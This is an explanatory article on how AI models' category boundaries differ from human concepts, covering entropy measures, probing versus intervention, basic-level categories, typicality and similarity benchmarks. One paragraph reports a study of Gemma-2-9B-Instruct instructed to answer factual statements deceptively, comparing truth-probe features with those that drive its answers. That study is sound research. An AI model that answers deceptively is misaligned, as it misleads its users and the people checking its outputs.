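# Differences in category granularity between human concepts and AI model representations

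## Categories, representations and three ways they can differ

Category granularity, or grain, is how finely a person or a machine divides a set of cases into kinds. A shopper may see only mushrooms where a mycologist sees forty species. Trained AI models also divide cases into kinds, but not necessarily the same kinds people use. A model can separate things that people treat as the same, group things that people keep apart, or draw its boundaries in different places. These differences matter to anyone who tests an AI system or tries to explain its behavior, because they do so in words that stand for human categories.

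### Categories and concepts

A category is a set of cases that someone or something treats as the same kind of thing for some purpose. Categories can vary with the purpose, so a vet and an airline have reason to divide dogs differently. A concept is the mental or computational state that a person or model uses to sort cases into a category and draw inferences about them. Someone with the concept of a bird can pick out the birds in a garden and expects a bird to fly off if a cat comes near.

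Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats concepts as mental representations, physical items in the thinker's brain that refer to things in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival view, that concepts are abilities. On this view, having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. A comparison of people with machines doesn't have to settle this disagreement, because on either view the evidence for a concept is how a person or machine sorts things and draws inferences about them.

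A concept does not need a word, and people seem to have some concepts that they cannot readily put into language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept in a neural network as a distinct, reusable unit of information that researchers can identify across contexts. The paper adds that such a concept may have no natural human description, and that researchers have mostly studied the ones that do.

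### How a model without a list of categories can have them

A neural network turns each input into a series of long lists of numbers, roughly one for each layer of processing. Each list is a representation, the pattern of internal activity that the model produces for that input. A list can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where inputs with similar lists lie close together. A feature is a property of the input, such as snow, that some unit or direction inside the network responds to. Researchers also use the word more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds "feature" applied to single neurons, to directions in the space and to parts of larger circuits, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right unit of analysis. Barez and colleagues are stricter, requiring that a feature's activity both predict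 the presence of a concept and affect the behavior that goes with it.

A traditional image classifier has a fixed list of categories, with one output for each label. Many newer models have no such list, but they can still have categories in the sense used here, because their representations may fall into groups.

Self-supervised image networks, which learn from pictures without labels, show this most clearly. *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) clustered such a network's representations of object categories that were new to it, and the clusters closely matched broad human classes, including reptiles. How well the representations match human categories depends on how the network learned. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025), networks trained by contrastive learning (making representations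 of altered versions of the same picture more similar and those of different pictures less similar) matched coarse human categories about as well as networks trained on labels did. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of a picture, matched them poorly.

### Split, merge and cross-cut

Take one set of cases and two divisions of it: P, the division people make, and M, the division the model makes. Each division places every case in exactly one category. (Real human categories have fuzzy edges and nest inside one another, so this is a simplification.)

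The model *splits* a human category when it spreads the members over two or more of its own categories. It *merges* human categories when one of its own categories contains members of several. It *cross-cuts* a human category when one of its own categories overlaps with it and each has members outside the other, so a cross-cut combines a split and a merge. Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2012) showed in *A Split-Merge Framework for Comparing Clusterings* that splits and merges can turn any division of a set of items into any other. Each starting category is split according to which target categories its members belong to, and the pieces that belong to the same target category are then merged.

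How large is a difference? Information theory supplies two measures, both of them conditional entropies. Suppose someone draws a case at random and reveals its human category. H(M|P) is the average amount of information still missing about which model category the case belongs to. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. When H(M|P) is zero, the human category settles the model's category, so the model draws no distinction that people do not. H(P|M) runs the other way. It is the information still missing about the human category once the model's category is known, and it counts the distinctions that only people draw. In symbols,

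H(M|P) = − Σ (n_pm / N) · log₂(n_pm / n_p)

Here N is the number of cases, n_p is the number in human category p, and n_pm is the number in both human category p and model category m. The sum runs over every pair of categories that share a case. For H(P|M), the size of model category m replaces n_p.

Twelve pictures are enough to illustrate how the measures behave. Three are of dogs indoors, three of dogs on snow, three of wolves and three of foxes. People see six dogs, three wolves and three foxes.

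Suppose the model splits the dogs by background. Half of the pictures show dogs, and for these the human label leaves two equally likely model categories, indoors and snow, which is one bit of uncertainty. For the wolves and foxes, the human label determines the model's category, so no uncertainty remains. H(M|P) is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits. H(P|M) is 0 because the model's category always determines the animal. The other cases are calculated the same way.

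| The model's groups | Number of categories | Bits only the model draws, H(M given P) | Bits only people draw, H(P given M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs; wolves; foxes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| indoor dogs; snow dogs; wolves; foxes | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| dogs; wolves with foxes | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| indoor dogs; snow dogs with wolves; foxes | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| indoor dogs; snow dogs; wolves with foxes | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

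The fourth row shows the cross-cut. That model has three categories, as people do, and they are the same sizes as people's: one with six pictures and two with three each. Counting the categories would therefore not reveal the difference.

In the last row, the model splits the dogs and merges wolves with foxes. No category boundaries cross, but both measures have exactly the same values as in the cross-cut, so they can't distinguish the two situations. Doing so requires checking which categories overlap. Xiang and colleagues use a graph that links each category in one set to every category in the other with which it shares a case. In the cross-cut, dogs, wolves and two of the model's categories form a single connected piece, whereas in the last row the dogs form one piece and the wolves and foxes form another.

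Researchers often add the two entropies into a single distance, the variation of information. That sum is 0.5 for both the plain split and the plain merge, so it hides the direction of the difference. *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-Off* (Tiffeau-Mayer, 2026) argues for keeping the two entropies separate, and proves that dividing a model's categories further can never raise H(P|M) or lower H(M|P). Either entropy alone is therefore easy to bring to zero. A model that gave each of the twelve pictures its own category would have an H(P|M) of 0 and an H(M|P) of about 2.1 bits. A model that put all twelve in a single category would have an H(P|M) of 1.5 bits and an H(M|P) of 0.

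Tiffeau-Mayer assumes that readers already have the correct classes and want a program to recover them, and therefore treats any further subdivision as needless. That assumption does not hold when comparing people with models. An extra boundary in M may mark a real difference that people overlook, so a high H(M|P) does not count against the model until someone has checked what the boundary separates.

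Both numbers also depend on the cases tested. If three more indoor dogs replaced the three snow dogs, the cross-cutting model would score 0 on both. The difference would still exist in the model, but no picture in the set would reveal it.

### Errors and words

A model can disagree with people about a case without having a different category. Suppose a model matches the human division except that it classifies one fox as a wolf. The measures are then 0.23 and 0.27 bits, although most people would call this an error. The pattern over further cases distinguishes an error from a cross-cut. If snow in the background predicts how the model classifies new dogs, its category boundary depends on snow. If nothing stable predicts which foxes it misclassifies, and the mistakes become rarer as the pictures get clearer, "error" is the better description.

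Philosophers call a harder version of this the disjunction problem, a name that goes back to Jerry Fodor's work in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a fox that, in poor light, sets off the mental state that dogs usually set off. The state could be a mistaken "dog" or a correct "dog or fox". One proposal is that the state's meaning depends only on what sets it off under normal viewing conditions. On this view, someone who still confuses the two animals in good light may have no concept of a dog, only a wider one that covers the dog family. One objection is that the state could then just as well mean "dog in good light", and philosophers have agreed on no solution. Testers of AI models avoid the difficulty by fixing the intended category in advance and counting departures from it as errors. That is reasonable for scoring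 a test, but it doesn't establish which category the model actually has.

A model and a person can also differ in the words they use for categories. Both entropies ignore names, so a model that outputs "Hund" for every dog and for nothing else scores 0 on both. It is more dangerous when the model and the person use the same word for different categories. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, cite an image classifier for which the label "wolf" had come to mean the snow behind the wolves. They compare such cases with an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist who both talk about "motion", by which the Aristotelian means changes of quality and the Newtonian means the mechanics of projectiles.

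### Four readings of "the model's category"

In practice, a researcher has to infer M from the model, and can do so in four ways. The researcher can sort the pictures by the model's answers, or train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's representations and see which divisions the probe recovers. A third way is to measure the distances between representations and group the pictures whose representations are close together. The fourth is to alter units inside the network and see which ones change the model's behavior, and therefore which distinctions affect its output.

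Different measurements may give different results for a single model. Suppose it answers "dog" for all six dogs, matching the human division. A probe may still recover the background from its representations, which is a split. The distances may place the snow dogs nearer the wolves than the other dogs, which is a cross-cut. If removing the snow signal leaves every answer unchanged, the split doesn't affect how the model names animals. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether an internal state carries information, whether it holds that information in a format later processing could use, and whether it affects what the system does. Research fields differ on which of these conditions a state must meet to be called a "representation".

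These gaps occur in practice. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after combining the classes in pairs under five labels. By the end of training, the representations of pictures with the same label seemed to have collapsed to a single point. But a clustering program could recover the original ten classes from the small variation that remained, so the network's representations still distinguished classes that its answers merged.

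Models that handle both pictures and text show the same gap on harder tasks. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used altered pictures in which the true count of something differed from the familiar one. In 62.5 percent of the cases where the larger of two models answered with the familiar count, a probe on at least one middle layer had given the true count more than half of its probability. In *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a model that had to match identical squiggles across images answered 41 percent of the questions correctly, while a probe on its internal state reached 64 percent. Other readouts, which compared the image representations directly, scored 100 percent, but that score means little because the matching images were identical pixel for pixel, so those readouts were measuring the input. A distinction present in the pictures can easily be decoded from a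 model that never uses it.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires intervening on the model's internal activity. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts squares and rectangles. They copied the internal activity for one object from a two-object picture into the network's processing of a one-object picture. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, even though probes could recover the count only poorly from such activity. In the last layers, probes recovered the count with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying the activity did not change the answer. In this one small network, tested on artificial images, how well probes recovered the count was therefore not a reliable guide to whether the activity affected the answer.

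Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found something similar in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer factual statements deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a few active entries from a large dictionary of features, to compare the features that a truth probe relies on with those that affect the model's true-or-false answer. The top hundred features on the two lists had only twelve in common. Removing shared features flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The gap was narrower when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Removing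 shared features then flipped 12 percent of the answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent, so the probe-only features did have some effect on the answers.

Distances between representations can also be biased towards properties that are simple to compute. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to report two yes-or-no properties of its input, one simple to compute and one complicated, and got both right on every new case. In the layer just before the output, the simple property accounted for over half of the variation and the complicated one for about 5 percent. The representations therefore form clear groups by the simple property and almost none by the complicated one. A researcher who looked only at distances would wrongly conclude that the network does not distinguish cases that differ only in the complicated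 property.

Intervention comes closest to showing what the model does, but it does not show everything either. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models. Researchers have found a single direction in the representation space that pushes a model towards or away from refusing a request. This does not show that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal, because undiscovered structures may have the same effect.

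## How finely people divide things

A researcher needs a human division to compare a model with before saying that the model splits or merges human categories, and people divide things in several ways. The same animal is a beagle, a dog and an animal, and anyone naming it has to pick one of those words. Most people pick the same word for an everyday object, but the choice varies with what a person knows and wants. Languages also differ in how finely they divide some domains, and people often disagree about borderline cases.

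### The basic level

The classic evidence comes from twelve experiments, most of them with American psychology students, that Rosch, Mervis and colleagues reported in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976). They used nine three-level hierarchies of everyday things. One had furniture at the top, then chairs, tables and lamps, then kinds of these such as kitchen chairs and floor lamps. They proposed that each hierarchy has a basic level, the most general level at which the members of a category still have a lot in common.

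In the first experiment, 200 students listed attributes of named things, and an attribute counted if at least six of the twenty students given a name listed it. Furniture had three such attributes. Chairs, tables and lamps had nine on average, and their narrower kinds had about ten. Going from furniture to chairs therefore added much more information than going from chairs to kitchen chairs. Body movements followed the same pattern. When students described how they use an object, their descriptions had one movement in common for furniture, but about twelve at each of the two lower levels.

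The basic level is also the one people use first. In one experiment, students heard a name, saw a picture and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. A correct match took 535 milliseconds for basic names such as "chair", 591 for broader names and 659 for narrower ones. Later experiments with invented categories and controlled names found the same advantage, so it is not explained by the fact that narrow names tend to be longer. When students named pictures freely, they used basic names almost every time. Even when the set contained two kinds of each object, which only narrower names could tell apart, 530 of the 540 answers were basic names. The students knew most of the narrower names.

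Three-year-olds already sort things at the level of categories like "cat". When they were shown three pictures and told to pick the two of the same kind, they were right 99 percent of the time if the matching pictures were, for example, both cats. They were right 55 percent of the time if the pair shared only a broader category, such as a cat and a fish. Guessing would have been right 33 percent of the time.

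Rosch and colleagues expected "maple" and "trout" to be basic categories, based on the work of anthropologists who study how people classify plants. For the students they tested, the basic level was instead one step up, at "tree" and "fish".

### Why a middle level wins

Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level as a compromise. Fine categories let a person predict more about each thing, but every extra distinction takes effort, and many are useless for the purpose at hand. Rosch and colleagues expressed this compromise through cue validity, the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a particular feature. A category's total cue validity is the sum of these probabilities over its features.

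The total depends heavily on which features count. Take eight items that form two broad groups of four, with two pairs inside each group. Each group has one feature that all its members share, each pair has three features of its own, and each item has one of its own. If only features common to every member count, the totals are 1 for a group, 3.5 for a pair and 2.75 for a single item, so the pairs score highest. If features that only some members have also count, the totals are 11, 5.5 and 2.75, so the broad groups score highest. With the second method, a broader category's total can never be lower than that of a category inside it, because widening a category never makes something with a given feature less likely to belong to it.

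The psychologists Mark Gluck and James Corter proposed a different measure in 1985, category utility. It asks how much better someone can guess an item's features after learning its category:

U(c) = P(c) · Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

The sum runs over all features. P(c) is the share of items that fall in category c, P(f) is the share of all items with feature f, and P(f|c) is the share of the category's members with that feature. The probabilities are squared because the formula assumes that people guess each feature as often as it occurs. Someone who knows an item's category guesses f with probability P(f|c), and the guess is right with the same probability, so the chance of a correct guess is P(f|c)². Multiplying by P(c) gives more weight to common categories.

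For the eight items, the numbers are as follows.

| Category | Share of items | Expected correct guesses, category known | Expected correct guesses, category unknown | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad group of four | 1/2 | 2.75 | 1.375 | 0.69 |
| Pair | 1/4 | 4.5 | 1.375 | 0.78 |
| Single item | 1/8 | 5 | 1.375 | 0.45 |

The figure for a pair is 4.5 because both members share four features (one from the group and three from the pair), and two item features, each belonging to only one member, add a quarter each. Knowing the exact item allows the most correct guesses, but each item comes up only one time in eight. Pairs best balance the number of correct guesses against how often the category comes up.

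The result depends on how the features are divided between the groups and the pairs. If each group has three features and each pair has only one, the broad groups score higher, 0.94 to 0.66. This is roughly the situation of someone who knows a lot about trees in general but little about what distinguishes a maple from a birch, which may be why "tree" was basic for the students. Which level is basic therefore depends on the features a person has noticed, not on the objects alone.

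### Knowledge, goals and language

Rosch and colleagues saw a hint of this in one participant, a former airplane mechanic, who listed far more attributes for airplanes than the other students did and pictured them from below, with their engines. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested the idea with dog experts and bird experts who all had at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices for the other group's animals.

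Outside their own field, the experts behaved like ordinary people. They listed many more new features for "dog" or "bird" than for particular breeds or species, and used the narrower name for only 21 percent of the pictures. In their own field, they listed almost as many new features for the narrower categories as for the basic one, and used the narrower name for 57 percent of the pictures. The rate was 74 percent for the bird experts and 40 percent for the dog experts. Birdwatchers spend their time telling species apart, whereas dog people often concentrate on one or two breeds.

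Expertise also affected recognition times. Bird experts took 635 milliseconds to confirm a bird's species and 616 to confirm that it was a bird, a negligible difference. With dogs, the same people took 731 milliseconds to confirm the breed and 638 to confirm that it was a dog.

Tanaka and Taylor do not conclude that experts acquire a second basic level. Even to a dog expert, "dog" is the most general level at which the animals share an overall shape, so by that definition the basic level has not moved. Experts do reach the level below more easily. If "basic" instead means the level people use first, it has moved at least part of the way down. The two definitions give the same answer for novices looking at familiar objects, so researchers did not have to choose between them in the early experiments.

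The level can also shift without a lifelong hobby. People recognize a penguin as a penguin faster than as a bird, because penguins look so unlike other birds. Whole communities can use finer categories too. Tanaka and Taylor cite anthropological work on the Tzeltal Maya, farmers in southern Mexico who identify common plants at the level of "oak" rather than "tree". Berkeley students may be unusual in using the broader category.

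Goals can change which things people group together, as well as the level at which they divide them. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied what he named ad hoc categories, which people put together for a purpose, such as things to save from a burning house. That category includes children, pets, jewelry and photo albums, which people wouldn't normally group together. It cuts across the usual hierarchy, since it includes jewelry but not the rest of the wardrobe. A person can use both groupings within the same minute without changing any belief about what jewelry is.

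Languages also differ in how finely they divide colors. Some have three or four basic color words and others have eleven or more, although their speakers see much the same colors. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) treats a color vocabulary as a code. A speaker has a color in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to recover the color from it. A larger vocabulary helps the listener but is more complex. Complexity here means the average number of bits a word carries about the speaker's color. It would be zero with a single word for all colors, and about 8.4 bits with a separate word for each of the 330 color chips in the standard survey, if every chip came up equally often.

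For any weight placed on accuracy, there is a naming system that minimizes complexity minus that weight times accuracy. The best systems for all weights form a curve, and no vocabulary can be both simpler and more accurate than a point on it. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that English and the 110 languages of the World Color Survey, most of them from small non-industrial societies, lie close to the curve. Languages with few color words sit near the simple end, and languages with many sit further along. A coarse vocabulary is therefore also efficient, but for a lower weight on accuracy. The best systems also have soft boundaries, so a color near an edge sometimes gets one word and sometimes the other, as it does among real speakers. The analysis depends on a model of how people perceive colors and an estimate of how often each color needs a name, and it does not show how languages came to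 lie near the curve.

### Typicality and unstable boundaries

People consider some members of a category better examples of it than others. In experiments that Rosch published in 1975, people rated on a seven-point scale how good an example of its category each item was. Psychologists call these ratings typicality, and dogs, for example, are more typical animals than platypuses. Rosch and Mervis explained typicality by family resemblance, meaning that a typical member shares many attributes with other members of its category and few with members of neighboring ones. *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (Scott, 2003) reviews Rosch's experiments and the dispute that followed them.

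Resemblance does not explain typicality in every category. The things people would save from a fire look little alike, yet photo albums are clearly better examples than saucepans. Barsalou found that the best predictors of typicality in goal-based categories were how often an item turns up as a member and how close it comes to an ideal. For food to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories, though a typical food has some.

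Category boundaries are also less stable for moderately typical items. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty students in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and gave the same answers the second time. They disagreed with one another about moderately typical items, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) reanalyzed 482 of the item-category pairs. For 324 of them, or two-thirds, between 5 and 95 percent of people said yes. The lists deliberately included many doubtful items, so this fraction doesn't apply to everyday things in general. But a yes-or-no label for any of those 324 pairs would record the majority answer and omit a real minority.

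How much people seem to agree on typicality depends on whether researchers compare group averages or individuals. Rosch reported high agreement by comparing the average ratings of two halves of a group. Barsalou compared individuals and found average correlations between 0.30 and 0.60 for pairs of people. Both results can be true because averaging cancels out individual differences. If two individuals' ratings correlate at 0.45, a standard formula predicts that the averages of two groups of thirty people will correlate at about 0.96.

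Barsalou also had people rate the same items again after delays of up to a month. At most of the delays, their second ratings correlated with their first at about 0.80. He concluded that people assemble concepts as needed rather than retrieving fixed ones from memory. He supported this with evidence that context changes typicality. People who had read about secretaries drinking a beverage on their morning break rated coffee and tea as better examples of a beverage than people without that context did.

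Scott is not persuaded. Most of the changes were on items of middling typicality, where ratings have the most room to vary, and people were more consistent when they ranked items instead of scoring them. In the secretaries example, readers may have switched from one stable concept, "beverage", to another, "beverage that secretaries drink in the morning". This reply is plausible but hard to test, because almost any effect of context could be described as a switch between concepts. On either view, a comparison between people and a machine has to use the same context for both.

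### Similarity or explanation

Although membership follows typicality closely, Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that categories cannot simply be clusters of similar things. Any two things are alike in countless respects, and Murphy and Medin proposed that people's theories of how the world works determine which respects count. For instance, a doctor classifies a patient under the disease that best explains the symptoms.

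One way to test this is to find cases where people judge something more similar to one category but more likely to belong to another. The psychologist Lance Rips, whose work Hampton discusses, devised several in 1989. In one, people imagined a round object halfway in size between the largest quarter (the American coin) and the smallest pizza they could think of. Across a set of such pairs, 69 percent found the object more similar to the category with a fixed size, like quarters, yet 63 percent judged that it belonged to the category that varies in size, like pizzas. In another, a birdlike creature came to look like an insect after exposure to hazardous chemicals. People found it more similar to an insect but thought it more likely to be a bird.

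Hampton replies that the first result needs no theory. Each category can have its own threshold, so an object must match closely to count as a quarter but only loosely to count as a pizza, and people can learn these thresholds from examples. Other researchers repeated the experiment and found the effect only when people reasoned aloud. The metamorphosis result is harder to dismiss. Hampton criticizes the design because each participant answered the questions about similarity, typicality and membership together and may have felt pressed to vary the answers. But he accepts that such invented cases may break the usual link between similarity and membership.

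Ordinary people also don't follow causal theories as faithfully as the objection supposes. Hampton told participants about an animal that had two zebra parents but, because of a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third said it was really a zebra. Similarly, only a third said that a fruit from an orange tree was an orange when it looked and tasted like a lemon.

Across the 482 pairs, Hampton found that typicality ratings from one group of people predicted about 86 percent of the variance in how often another group accepted an item as a member of the category. Among the 324 doubtful items, the correlation was 0.85, or about 72 percent of the variance. People accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than typicality predicted, and accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. The appearance or everyday use of these items suggests a different category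 than their biology does.

So similarity predicts most everyday judgments, and knowledge of an item's nature matters when the two conflict. These figures don't settle the theoretical dispute, because Hampton counts parentage and internal organs among the attributes that make things similar, and with those included, the two accounts predict much the same. The remaining question is whether hidden causes override appearances or are only weighed against them. The zebra answers suggest that people weigh the two, though the chemical accident suggests that they sometimes let causes override appearances.

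### Two people, one word

Most of these experiments reported averages, but Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, studied how many versions of a concept exist in a population. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each person one target from a set of ten animals or ten American politicians. Someone with the target "finch" saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose the animal in each pair that was more similar to a finch. People answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88 percent of the time.

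A clustering program then grouped people whose answers were similar, with an allowance for that level of inconsistency and a bias toward fewer groups. It found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people fell into the same group ranged from 14 to 70 percent for the animals and from 13 to 33 percent for the politicians.

People had little idea how many others shared their answers. On each question, they also guessed how many people in a hundred would give the same answer. Their guesses stayed at about two-thirds almost regardless of actual agreement, rising only when it passed about 80 percent. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared thought most people agreed with them.

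A second experiment used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a finch is smart, and the program again found several groups for each word. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of that disagreement may be about the word "graceful" rather than about seals.

The study measured differences in what people associate with a category and how they relate it to others, more than differences in where they draw its boundary. The percentages therefore don't mean that most people disagree about which birds are finches. Two people could sort a thousand photographs of birds identically and still differ on whether a finch is more like a whale or a seal. The percentages also depend on the questions. Marti and colleagues expect that a longer or more difficult set would reveal more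 variants, so the range of 14 to 70 percent is specific to this test.

### What a human benchmark has to include

A fair benchmark needs human answers at more than one level of detail. Suppose a model sorts the eight items from the earlier example into their four pairs. The model adds one bit of distinction compared with a person who sorts them into the two broad groups, but none compared with a person who also uses pairs. If the only human data are basic-level names, a model that distinguishes dog breeds appears to split a human category, even though any dog breeder would make the same division.

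Comparing a model with people requires data on individuals, because the distance between people sets the scale for the distance between people and the model. Suppose half of a large population sorts items into groups and the other half sorts them into pairs, and the two sortings differ by one bit. Two people chosen at random then differ by half a bit on average. A model that sorts into pairs also differs from a random person by half a bit on average, so it is as close to people as they are to one another. Comparing it only with the people who sort into groups would double the measured difference. For items near a boundary, the human data should include the full spread of responses and how often the same person answers differently the second time, because that inconsistency limits how reliably any model can predict a person's answer.

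A benchmark needs instructions that state the purpose of the grouping and a description of the people whose answers set the standard. "Put together the things that belong together" could call for a taxonomy or a packing list, and a model that guesses the wrong one has misunderstood the task but may still have the same categories as people. Students, birdwatchers and Tzeltal farmers would provide different standards for a test on plants and animals. The right standard depends on who will use the system, so a model that helps birdwatchers should match the way birdwatchers group things.

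Finally, some test items should separate appearance from causes, as the altered zebra and the whale do. The two usually agree on ordinary items, so a model that uses only appearance could match people almost perfectly. The people who supply the standard have to judge these items too, because the altered animal is a zebra by textbook biology, but two-thirds of Hampton's participants did not call it one.

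## Measuring whether a model's similarities match people's

Researchers often test whether the things people find alike also lie close together in a model's representations. The alternative is to compare how people and the model sort the same items into categories, but this works only if both have clear categories. Many models have no list of labels, and people disagree about borderline cases.

### Representational similarity analysis

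Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their tables of distances between the same items. It can compare a model with people even though their data can't be matched directly, since a model may represent a picture as a list of thousands of numbers while a person may judge it with a mouse click. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who in 1970 compared the relations among items instead of the items themselves.

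A researcher presents the same set of items to people and to the model, then builds a table for each with the distance between every two items. Eight items have 28 distances between them, and 1,854 items have about 1.7 million. For a model, the distance is often one minus the correlation between the lists of numbers that represent the two items. For people, it can come from similarity judgments, from how often they confuse the two items or from how long they take to tell them apart. The researcher then ranks the distances in each table and correlates the ranks. The result, Spearman's correlation, is 1 if the two tables put the distances in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

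*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) recommends comparing the ranks of distances, because researchers seldom know how a model's distances translate to the differences people perceive. If one pair of items is twice as far apart in the model as another pair, people may not see it as twice as different.

RSA fits no parameters to the human data, but a researcher can still inflate the score by picking the best of a network's many layers, since one may match people well by luck. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, guarded against this by choosing the best layer on one set of objects and reporting its score on another.

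### Choosing the odd one out

Rating all 1.7 million pairs of 1,854 objects would take far too long, and people use rating scales differently, so the largest collection of human similarity data uses a simpler task. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, showed people three photographs at a time online and asked which object was the odd one out, without saying what should make an object odd. The final data contain 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people. These cover a small fraction of the 1.06 billion possible sets of three, but they include each pair of objects about eight times on average.

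In this task, the similarity of two objects is the probability that people keep them together, averaged over all possible third objects. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* uses this definition for both people and image models. People would almost always keep a beagle and a poodle together if the third object were a teapot, but less often if it were a wolf.

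Eight choices per pair are too few to estimate such a probability directly, since the standard error could be as large as 0.18. Hebart and colleagues therefore fitted a model that gives each object a position on 66 dimensions, such as how colorful or how animal-related it is. A common rule for turning similarities into choices is

P(a is odd) = exp(S_bc) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

Here S_bc is the similarity of objects b and c. If S_bc is 2 and the other two similarities are 0, the rule gives a 79 percent chance that people choose a. The fitted positions also give a distance for every pair, including pairs that people saw only a few times.

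Random guessing would correctly predict a third of the choices. The upper limit, which researchers call a noise ceiling, depends on how much people agree. When many people judged the same triplets, a person's answer matched the majority answer of the others about 68 percent of the time. A model that doesn't know who is answering can hardly beat that. The 66-dimension model correctly predicted 64 percent of new choices, which is almost nine-tenths of the way from chance to the ceiling.

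The ceiling is higher for a single person. People who saw the same triplet twice gave the same answer 86 percent of the time, though they may have remembered some answers, because as few as 16 other trials separated the two. The gap between 68 and 86 percent suggests that much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. A model that reaches 68 percent matches the majority as well as can be expected, but it may still be a poor model of any particular person.

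RSA has a noise ceiling too. Nili and colleagues average everyone's distance tables and correlate each person's table with that average. This overestimates the ceiling because each person's own table is part of the average. Correlating each table with the average of the other people's tables underestimates it. The true ceiling lies between the two, and a model that reaches this range does as well as the noise in the data allows.

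The THINGS choices contain little information about fine distinctions. Each object appears in only one photograph, so the data can't show whether people see two pictures of dogs as different kinds of dog. The objects also come from a list of things that have names in American English. Random triplets rarely contain several similar objects. If the 1,854 objects fell into 50 categories of equal size, only about 1,700 of the 4.7 million triplets would contain three members of the same category. The choices still contain some fine detail, since a model fitted to the full data predicted similarity ratings within categories better than an earlier model fitted to 1.46 million choices did, for seven of eight separate datasets.

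### How a high score can hide a difference in grain

We can reuse the eight items from the basic-level example, in two groups of four with two pairs in each. People's distances are now 1 within a pair, 2 between pairs in the same group and 10 between groups. One model does not distinguish the pairs, so its distances are 1 within a group and 10 between groups. Another model has the same three distances as people but pairs the items wrongly, putting a with c and b with d where people pair a with b and c with d.

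| Model | Spearman, all 28 distances | Spearman, 12 distances within groups | Same odd one out as people, all triplets | Same odd one out, triplets within a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Erases the pairs | 0.97 | undefined, all tied | 90% | 33% |
| Pairs items wrongly | 0.90 | −0.50 | 86% | 0% |

Both faulty models score 0.90 or more, although neither has any of the pairs that people see. Sixteen of the 28 distances are between the groups. In people's table, these tie at an average rank of 20.5, while distances within pairs average 2.5 and distances between pairs in the same group average 8.5. Any model that keeps the groups apart therefore gets the largest difference in rank right, which almost determines the score.

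Odd-one-out choices have the same weakness. Of the 56 possible triplets, 48 contain two items from one group and one from the other, so people and both models choose the single item. In the remaining eight, the correct choice depends on the pairs. The model that erases the pairs has to guess on these, and the model with the wrong pairs gets all eight wrong.

Correlation is also symmetric, so RSA can't distinguish a split from a merge. If people saw only the two groups and the model added the pairs, the score would again be 0.97. The two conditional entropies do distinguish these cases, and a researcher can also tell them apart by looking at the tables. When a model has merged pairs that people separate, its distances within a group are equal and people's are not.

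With noisy data, Spearman's correlation can even favor a model that is too coarse. Nili and colleagues simulated measurements from a set of known distances and found that two models with only broad categories outscored the true model. Noise makes some of the true model's predictions about the order of distances look wrong. A model with many tied distances doesn't predict their order, so noise in that order has little effect on its score.

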